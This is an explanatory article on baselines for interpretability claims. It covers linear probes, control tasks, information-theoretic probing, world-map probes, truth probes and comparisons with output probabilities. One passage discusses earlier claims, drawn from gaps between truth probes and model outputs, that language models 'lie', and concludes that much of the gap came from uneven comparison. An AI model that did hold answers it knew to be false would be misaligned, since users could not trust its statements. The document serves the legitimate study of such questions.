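# Simple baselines for interpretability claims: linear probes, output probabilities and prompt controls

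## What is an interpretability claim, and what would count as a simpler explanation?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. For a language model, researchers record the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, look for structure in them, and describe what that structure does. A typical finding is that one pattern of numbers appears when a statement is true, or that a few components carry out a particular task. Some of these findings have a simpler explanation. If the words of a prompt already give away the answer, a pattern that seems to detect the answer may only reflect those words.

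A baseline is an easier method or a simpler explanation, tested on the same data as the internal finding. Many studies lack one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists missing baselines among the field's main evaluation problems, because without a comparison against behavioural methods, random activations or single neurons, nobody can tell whether a new method has extracted anything meaningful.

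### From a prompt to a probability

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector at "is" can receive information from "Australia". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

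Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken to a shared memory. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k)$$

where h₀ is the vector from the initial lookup. The vector at one token and one layer is an activation, or hidden state. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much any single component put into it.

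After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with logits of 4 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney", 1 for "Melbourne" and 0 for "the". Their probabilities would be about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. The log-probability of "Canberra" is the natural logarithm of its probability, about −0.36. The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Ranking candidate answers by that sum is the standard way to score multiple-choice questions without further training, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses it as the main comparison for a method based on activations.

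### Reading and editing activations

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations, while the model stays unchanged. It multiplies each entry of an activation h by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get the score w·h + b. A simpler version subtracts the average activation of the negative cases from that of the positive cases. The difference gives a direction, and the score of a new activation is how far it extends along that direction.

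A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a latent, and a person or another language model usually gives it a verbal label after looking at texts that activate it strongly. The label is a hypothesis. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a good label predicts when the latent is active on new text but does not establish the latent's causal role.

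Other methods change the model's activations while it runs. Steering adds a vector to the activations to change the output. Ablation removes a component's activation, often by setting it to zero or to an average value. Patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input. For example, one could take an activation from "The capital of France is", insert it into the Australian prompt, and see whether "Paris" becomes more likely.

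A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) describes the aim as finding the minimal subnetwork responsible. The usual tests are necessity (the behaviour degrades without the circuit) and sufficiency (the behaviour survives when only the circuit works normally).

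Much of the evidence is reported as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a probe scores a model's answers to five questions. The three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two incorrect answers score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUROC does not mean that an answer scored 0.9 has a 90% chance of being correct.

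### Four kinds of claim

If a research team says that a direction "encodes whether the model will answer correctly", they could mean at least four different things by "encodes".

| Claim | The finding in this form | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A probe can read from the activation at the end of the question whether the coming answer will be correct. | Prediction above chance on new questions |
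| Use | The model relies on this direction when it produces its answer. | A specific change in the output after an edit to the direction |
| Mechanism | Particular attention heads retrieve a stored fact, write the success of the retrieval along this direction, and later layers read it to choose between answering and declining. | Tests of each step and of the links between them |
| Added value | The direction predicts errors better than cheaper methods do. | A comparison with those methods on the same questions |

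The easiest claim to establish is that information is present in a model's activations, and its presence is often unsurprising. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a 2026 study of how models handle conflicting instructions, calls an accurate linear direction "the prior expectation, not a surprise", because a model that produces both outcomes must somewhere carry the difference between them. If a layer's activations predict that a model will refuse a request, Joshi and colleagues allow the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.

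The gap between presence and use is familiar from neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. The paper also distinguishes causal relevance from causal role, which corresponds to the difference between use and mechanism. An edit can show that a component matters to the output without showing what the component computes.

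Added value is independent of the other three. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict which of several models would solve a maths problem, then sent the problem to that model. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. That saving doesn't depend on whether any of the models uses the signal the probes detect. Conversely, a description of an addition circuit could be correct in every detail and still be useless for predicting answers, since a pocket calculator does that better. A tie with a baseline is therefore more direct evidence about added value than about the other three.

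### Rivals to the correctness direction

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) reported a real finding close to the invented one in *No Answer Needed*. They recorded activations at the last token of a question, before the model had generated anything, and took the difference between the averages for correctly and incorrectly answered questions. They tested six open models from 2024 and early 2025. For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting direction predicted success on trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.804. A direction that has little to do with a model's assessment of its own answer could produce such an AUROC in at least five ways.

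The words of a question may be enough to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Albert Einstein's year of birth is an easier question than a professional wrestler's, and a classifier can learn such differences from the text alone. Cencerrado and colleagues trained one on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question. On the trivia set it scored 0.852 for Llama 3.1 8B and beat the direction for five of the six models. The order reversed on unfamiliar sets of factual questions. For the same Llama model, the direction scored 0.732 against the text classifier's 0.663 on which country a city belongs to, and 0.722 against 0.630 on birth years. These transfer results support the claim that the direction adds predictive value beyond the question's text for factual questions, which the trivia result alone would not. On grade-school maths problems,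 neither method scored much above 0.6 for any model.

Cruder descriptions of the input can also predict the outcome well. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a classifier given only labels for the constraint type, the two competing styles and the direction of the conflict reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes).

Difficulty is harder to rule out than wording as a simpler explanation, because any competent reader might pick it up from the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues probed for how hard students had found a set of competition maths problems and how often the model solved them. The probes' rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. For a classifier based on word frequencies, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.74 and 0.25 to 0.47. The activations therefore hold more information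 than the word counts do, but much of what a probe finds in them could be difficulty as people experience it. Some of it is probably something else, because for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from 2025, the probe predicted failures better than the human difficulty ratings did.

Another test is to train a probe on model B's activations to predict model A's errors. If it does as well as a probe on A's own activations, the signal is not private to A. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three models from 2024. On the full test sets, the other models' activations did about as well for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three in maths. But the models succeeded or failed together on roughly 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions, so a probe could predict A's errors using B's signal about its own. Where the models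 disagreed, a model's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions, about 5%, and none in maths. The same trends held for Qwen-3-32B, a larger model from 2025. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that, when models judged questions and answers as text, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B better than Llama3-70B did.

Researchers can also hold the question fixed and compare several attempts at it. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) computes AUROC by ranking passing attempts only against failing attempts at the same problem. Problem difficulty then cannot explain the result, but another difference between the attempts might. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which reads activations partway through an answer, the correct attempt stated its final answer later than the incorrect one in 78% of 237 pairs. A probe could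 score well on those pairs by detecting how close the model was to finishing.

The model's output confidence is a competing explanation because the same activations produce the output probabilities. A direction found in those activations may recover information that could be read more easily from the log-probability of the answer.

A response bias can also create a spurious correctness signal. If a model answers "yes" to every question in a yes/no test, it is right exactly when the true answer is "yes", so any feature of the questions that correlates with a true "yes" will predict correctness. A preference for option A has the same effect if the position of the correct option varies between questions. Cencerrado and colleagues used only open-ended questions, mainly to keep lucky guesses out of the labels, but this also rules out a preference for an option letter. For multiple-choice tests,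 *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates whether an option's content is correct from which letter the model is about to output, which a single correctness label would mix.

Lastly, the classifier may be too flexible. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate up to 4,097 points in general position under any labelling, even one made by coin flips. A perfect fit on 1,000 training questions is therefore worthless as evidence. Testing on new questions reveals this problem, and control tasks, which train the probe on random labels, measure it. Choosing among layers adds more flexibility. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* picks the best layer using the same scores it reports, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Cencerrado and colleagues chose their layers on 10,000 trivia questions reserved for the purpose, and their difference of averages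 has almost nothing to tune, so flexibility is a weak objection to their result, weaker than difficulty.

### Why an intervention does not settle the matter

Even if steering a model towards the "correct" end of a direction raises its accuracy, rival explanations still need testing, because the direction may track the model's confidence. Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions to which a model replied "I don't know" lay at the far negative end of their direction, and they counted those replies as incorrect. They accept that one could also read it as a confidence direction.

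In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. After steering, it declines none and guesses 5 of those 20 correctly, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. Steering caused the rise, but a greater willingness to answer explains it completely. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Here "correctness" and "willingness to answer" are in the same class, and repeating the experiment on more questions of the same kind will not separate them.

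Edits can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept they target. Barez and colleagues warn that attempts to erase one piece of information may leave some of it behind or disturb other concepts. They recommend comparing an ablation with the removal of random components of the same size, and checking the ablation's effect on unrelated behaviours. If a random vector of equal length lowers accuracy as much as the "correctness" direction does, the drop is only weak evidence that the direction represents correctness.

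An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is also hard to interpret, because the model may never have relied on the component, or may have had another way to produce the same result. Hu and colleagues describe models in which later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies between inputs. They compare this with the zebra finch, in which briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but the bird recovers from the deficits caused by permanent damage to that region.

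Hu and colleagues recommend stating beforehand what operation a component performs, and predicting from that what an edit should and shouldn't change. In the steering example, the team could measure accuracy only on the 80 questions that the model attempted both before and after the edit. If it is still 60 out of 80, the edit is better described as changing the model's willingness to answer.

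## When does a successful probe show something about the model?

Teams often get steering directions from probes. If a probe learned the wrong thing in training, later experiments with its direction are about the wrong thing too. Probe training is ordinary machine learning and does not depend on how the model uses its activations.

### Training a probe

Suppose the label is whether a statement is true. A researcher runs a few thousand labelled statements through the model and saves the activation at the last token of each, at one chosen layer. The last token is the usual choice because attention can bring it information from every earlier token. The probe turns each activation h into a probability:

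$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The function σ squeezes the probe's score, w·h + b, into the range from 0 to 1. This is logistic regression, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used alongside the simpler difference of averages. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

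where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A confident mistake adds a lot to the loss, and a confident correct answer adds almost nothing.

The weights w and the bias b start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every statement. To reduce the loss on one statement, the procedure adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to the weights and the same multiple of (y − p) to b. For a true statement with the activation (2, −1) and a multiple of 0.1, the weights become (0.1, −0.05) and b becomes 0.05. The statement's score rises from 0 to 0.30, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.57, and its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. The procedure repeats this over all the statements until the loss stops falling. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, to reduce the probe's fit to chance patterns in the training set, and then measure accuracy on new statements.

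A probe trained this way will use anything in h that correlates with the label, so it can succeed even if the model never computed whether the statement was true. The probe may compute the label itself. For example, if an activation merely stores two numbers, a large enough classifier can learn to add them. The probe may also memorise which words appeared in true training statements. Or the dataset may contain a surface cue, for instance if its false statements are longer on average.

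### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for memorisation. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 network. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

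| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and more than 21 points higher on random ones. The linear probe also memorised a lot, since it reproduced 71% of the random tags. The most popular way to restrain a probe was then dropout, which switches off random units during training. It left the larger MLP's selectivity at 4.1, and shrinking the hidden layer worked much better.

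Selectivity also distinguished two representations with nearly equal probe accuracy. Linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word-level inputs, so accuracy alone would suggest that training contributed almost nothing to that layer. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

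Barez and colleagues still present the method as a standard check, and they take high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That conclusion is too strong when the probe can rely on a surface cue. A probe that labels every word ending in "-ly" as an adverb would do well on the real tags and badly on the random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it used only spelling.

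### The case for the strongest probe

The main objection to control tasks came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define the aim of probing as measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss can't be lower than it, so a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, researchers should always use the strongest probe available, because limiting a probe to make it selective only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.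 They point out that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument creates a problem for probing in general. If every sentence produces a different set of activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about the model. The information could still differ in how easy it is to extract. They recommend studying ease of extraction but don't define it.

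The experiments compared activations from a multilingual version of BERT, a 2018 language model, with fastText vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. For part-of-speech tags, BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. In English, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits, and 0.23 bits remained with BERT against 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, fastText did better, with 0.23 bits against 0.36. In theory, BERT cannot do worse, because its activations contain the word's identity and more, so the reversal reflects how hard it is to train a probe on limited data. BERT did better in every language at labelling the grammatical relation between two words, but by at most 12% of the initial uncertainty.

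Another objection, raised in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), is that success on random labels may not come from the probe alone. The paper tested a method that prompts a model for the tags, and the method scored 74% on a random-tag control. It would have ranked last in the study on selectivity, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

A linear probe can also miss information that a network uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output layer with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The linear probe did succeed in runs where the network arranged the numbers in a circle. Saurez and colleagues argue that a feature must take a linear form if the model reads it through a linear map, such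 as the output layer of an ordinary language model. A linear probe is therefore a reasonable stand-in for such a map, but its failure does not show that the information is absent.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the large probe and measure the effort it needs. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

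Bob does not have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any prediction. Both of them then train the same probe on it, use that probe to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels, t₁ labels in the first block and S blocks in all, the total cost is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

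where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A pattern that the probe can pick up from a few examples gives a short code. One that it has to memorise word by word gives a long code, even if the final accuracy is high.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large two-layer MLP. On the first layer, accuracy differed modestly between real tags (97.5%) and random ones (91.9%), but code length differed much more, at 96 kilobits against 515. On ELMo's word-level input vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the real tags still had the shorter code (173 kilobits against 302). Code length also stayed stable across ten probe sizes, whereas accuracy did not. A short code does not rule out surface cues, because the "-ly" rule is simple to learn and would also produce one.

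### What each control removes

Several other controls change the data or the model instead of the measure.

| Control | What it removes | What can still produce a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Any link between activations and labels | Overfitting, or leaks between training and test data |
| Randomly initialised model | Everything the model learned in training | Word identity and the architecture |
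| Input embeddings | The work of the model's layers | Associations stored in the word vectors |
| Word-count classifier on the prompt | The model itself | Vocabulary that goes with the label |
| Grouped split | Related items on both sides of the split | Cues that all the groups share |

Shuffling a probe's training labels can test whether it relies on one suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate hidden states that recovered an answer when patched from those that failed. States from early in a chain of reasoning recovered more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. In the main analysis, all 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263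 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a difference that position cannot explain.

How well a probe does on a randomly initialised model depends heavily on the label. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a probe on the untrained network reached 96% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, because the word alone usually determines the tag. The truth of a statement, however, depends on how its words combine. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on statements about which class an animal belongs to. With Llama 3.1 8B's normal weights, every probe reached an AUROC of 1.0. With random weights, the scores were between 0.50 and 0.58. Bao and colleagues conclude that pretraining produces the truth direction. The result shows that pretraining mattered, but pretraining also teaches a model which words tend to occur together, and the probes could be detecting that instead of truth.

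Grouped splits matter when a dataset contains near-duplicates or groups of related items. If one Stephen King novel is in the training set and another is in the test set, a probe can predict release dates fairly well from the author's identity. Putting all of an author's works in the same set prevents this.

### A probe at 90% and a word counter at 86%

Suppose a probe predicts whether a request is harmful. The test set has 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. The probe gets 900 right, and a classifier that sees only how often each word occurs gets 860 right. (If 85% of the requests had been harmless, answering "harmless" every time would already score 85%, so the balance of the labels matters.)

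The two scores don't show whether the classifiers fail on the same requests. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test requests, both are right on 820, only the probe is right on 80, only the word counter is right on 40, and both are wrong on 60. The probe's lead is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 6. With 100 test requests in the same proportions, the interval would run from about −3 to 11, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

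On the 140 requests that the word counter gets wrong, the probe gets 80 right, or 57%. A probe that used exactly the same word cues would have got none of them right, so this probe has picked up something else. But it does only a little better than chance when the vocabulary is misleading. Its 4-point lead could also reflect the word counter's limits, since word counts ignore order and a better text classifier might reach 90% without any access to the model.

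The most useful next step is a test set in which vocabulary doesn't help, with harmless requests such as how to kill a frozen computer process and harmful ones in bland language. If the word counter falls to 52% and the probe to 58%, most of the original 90% probably came from vocabulary. If the probe stays at 85%, vocabulary probably doesn't explain most of its accuracy. The team should also check whether some requests are rewordings of others. If the 1,000 requests are ten versions each of 100 originals, the team should keep all versions of an original in either the training set or the test set, and calculate the confidence interval as if there were 100 cases.

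### Maps of places and dates

One of the best-known probing results is that language models contain a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, along with artworks, news headlines and places in the United States and New York. They ran each one through Llama 2, an open model family from 2023, and saved the activation at its last token. A linear probe then predicted latitude and longitude, or a date, from that activation. Because these are numbers, not categories, they used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

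Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that. For the 7-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.88 for world places and 0.79 for the year a historical figure died. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 0.91 and 0.84. Scores for New York locations were much lower, at 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. MLP probes did little better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark took the results as evidence that language models learn more coherent representations of the world rather than "superficial statistics".

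They also raised a serious alternative explanation, that a model might have a separate yes/no feature for each country and no map. The probe could then learn each country's coordinates from the training labels and place every city at the centre of its country. To test this, they held out one country at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.17. The probes put held-out countries in roughly the right direction but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real spatial feature. Holding out a century barely affected the date predictions.

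### The same maps from word vectors

One direct test of the "superficial statistics" explanation uses static word vectors. Each word has one vector, computed from the words near it in a large body of text, and no network processes the name. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran this test on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and figures, with the same training and test split. Predictions from the average vector of the words in a name had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. His probes on Llama 2 7B reproduced the published scores to within 0.01.

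Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These vectors are still fixed, but each refers to the correct place or person. The scores below are for test items that have such a vector.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
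| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B, a smaller 2023 model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors matched Llama 2 on year of death, where the difference in R² was within the margin of error. Llama 2 was clearly better on places, with less than a third of the article vectors' median error. The comparison favours the article vectors in one respect, because a language model has to identify the place or person from the name. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied much of the data.

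R² is a poor measure of whether there is a map. Guessing the average position of the correct country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any model. Knowing the century gives 1.00 for year of death, to two decimal places. A map should also put places in the right order within a country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe, an advantage for the model, but a small one in absolute terms. When Barenholtz held out entire continents, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average position. Llama 2 and Pythia kept a small positive R² (0.19 and 0.11) when he held out whole periods of history, while the static vectors fell below zero.

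In a further analysis, Barenholtz removed everything from Llama 2 7B's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, the probe's ordering of places by latitude had a correlation of 0.55 with the true ordering. After he also removed what the averaged word vectors could predict, the correlation was still 0.46. The activations therefore contain some information about where places are within a country that neither the country nor these word vectors explain.

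Gurnee and Tegmark had answered an earlier form of the objection in their 2023 paper. They noted that earlier studies recovering locations from word vectors covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. That answer doesn't address Barenholtz's test, which uses tens of thousands of items from Gurnee and Tegmark's own data. Their better defenses are their results from the 70-billion-parameter model, which Barenholtz did not test, and their experiments on individual neurons, which concern whether the model uses the information. Coordinates can still be read from Llama 2's activations, but the high R² alone is weak support for the claim that the model has a map.

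Barenholtz found a similar pattern for a reported "pain" direction in 25 open models. A keyword classifier separated sentences about pain from control sentences with an AUROC of 0.73, and an independent review had concluded from such scores that the separation was not due to vocabulary. Static word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, against 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. A text baseline rules out only the cues it can detect, and keyword counts detect few. The language models had a clearer advantage in separating pain from intense positive experiences, where the word vectors reached only 0.66 to 0.71.

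### How far truth probes transfer

If a probe has found a model's representation of truth, it should work on datasets it has never seen. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 2 7B Chat using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was right 82% of the time on new TruthfulQA items but only 54% on average across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%, so most of what it had learned was specific to TruthfulQA. Asking the model whether an answer was correct scored 63% on the same eight datasets.

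Training a probe on more than 40 datasets raised its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task to about 70%. The variety of the data mattered more than the amount, and about ten examples from each dataset were enough for good results. Liu and colleagues take these results as support for a truth representation shared across tasks. The results could also mean that varied training data stops the probe from using cues that work in only one dataset, but not cues that many datasets share.

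Negated statements are harder to classify from word associations alone. A probe that rates "Paris is in France" as true only because the two names often occur together would also rate "Paris is not in France" highly. Adding "not" shifts the average word vector of every statement in much the same way, so a linear probe on these averages that ranked the positive statements perfectly would rank the negated ones almost perfectly backwards.

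Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, five with Llama 3.1 70B, and all six with the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. The choice of probe made little difference for the stronger models, so the improvement probably came from the models. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a lenient threshold since 0.5 is chance level, and the newest models they tested date from 2024. Even so, an AUROC well above 0.5 on negated statements is evidence that a probe detects more than which words occur together.

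## Do hidden states say more than the model's own output probabilities?

A probe that detects more than the words of the prompt may still be unnecessary. The model's output probabilities come from the same run as the activations and already give some indication of whether an answer is right. Showing that a probe adds value therefore requires comparing it with those probabilities.

### Four scores from the output

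Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Frankenstein*. The model gives the first token "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "Byron" 0.35 and one other token 0.05. After "Mary", it gives "Shelley" a probability of 0.55, and most of the rest goes to "Wollstonecraft". Researchers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score in several ways.

The summed log-probability of an answer y with T tokens, given a prompt x, is

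$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For "Mary Shelley" this sum is −0.51 − 0.60 = −1.11, and for "Byron" it is −1.05. The wrong answer scores higher because the model has split the probability of the right answer between two ways of writing it. Dividing the sum by T gives the length-normalised log-probability, which is −0.55 for "Mary Shelley" and still −1.05 for "Byron", so the right answer now scores higher.

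Next-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, whichever token is correct:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v \mid x) \log p(v \mid x)$$

At the first token of the answer, H is 0.82 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three tokens were equally likely.

For P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the logits z for "Yes" and "No":

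$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

Logits of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Agreement among samples doesn't require logits. The researcher has the model answer again a few times with some randomness and calculates the fraction of new answers that match the original, so two matches out of three give 0.67. This score takes the most compute of these because the model has to write every extra answer in full.

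The scores can move in different directions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tracked several of them through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. The model's stated confidence fell as users kept replying, even when its accuracy stayed flat or rose. The length-normalised likelihood often rose on the same turns. P(True) barely moved, except that it fell by 0.85 on average when the model switched to a plausible wrong answer proposed by a user. The score from a probe trained on the correctness of first answers rose both when an answer stayed wrong and when it became right. On questions outside the probe's training set, however, this pattern did not hold for most of the other models. A probe that beats one output score may therefore not beat the others.

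### Why the baseline needs training too

A probe learns its weights and threshold from labelled examples, whereas a raw output score uses no labels. For instance, if a model is biased towards "true" whatever the claim, its raw probabilities will misclassify many false claims that a shifted threshold would classify correctly.

Early work on truth probes often made this uneven comparison. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined why probes were more accurate than the answers of GPT2-XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), a gap some researchers had taken as a sign that models "lie". On CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, comparing GPT-J's probabilities for "true" and "false" gave the right answer 50.4% of the time, while a linear probe was right 71.0% of the time. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the gap was less than one percentage point. Confident disagreements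 between probe and output were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output was uncertain, and the probe's probabilities matched its actual accuracy much better than the output probabilities matched theirs.

Liu, Casper and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, so its output, like the probe, had been trained for the task. The fine-tuned model's answers then beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, while the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Much of the probe's original advantage probably came from its training.

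A fitted baseline is a cleaner comparison than fine-tuning because it leaves the model unchanged. It trains a small classifier on the model's output scores, using the same labels and the same train-test split as the probe. Fitting can raise accuracy a great deal, because accuracy depends on the threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, so fitting a logistic regression to a single score can reverse the order but cannot otherwise change it. Fitting also improves AUROC when the classifier combines several scores.

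### What the final hidden state must contain

The model computes its logits from the final hidden state, so the logits cannot contain information about a label that the state lacks. An ideal classifier given the final state would therefore never do worse than one given the logits. The reverse is almost true. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 logits and only 4,096 entries in its final state, so one could usually recover the state from the full list of logits, apart from its overall scale. Most of the information loss comes later, when a researcher reduces the logits to one number such as the entropy.

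The guarantee covers only the final state. A probe on a middle layer reads the activation at one token, and later layers can still bring in information from other tokens before the model computes its logits. The output can therefore reflect information that the probed activation lacks.

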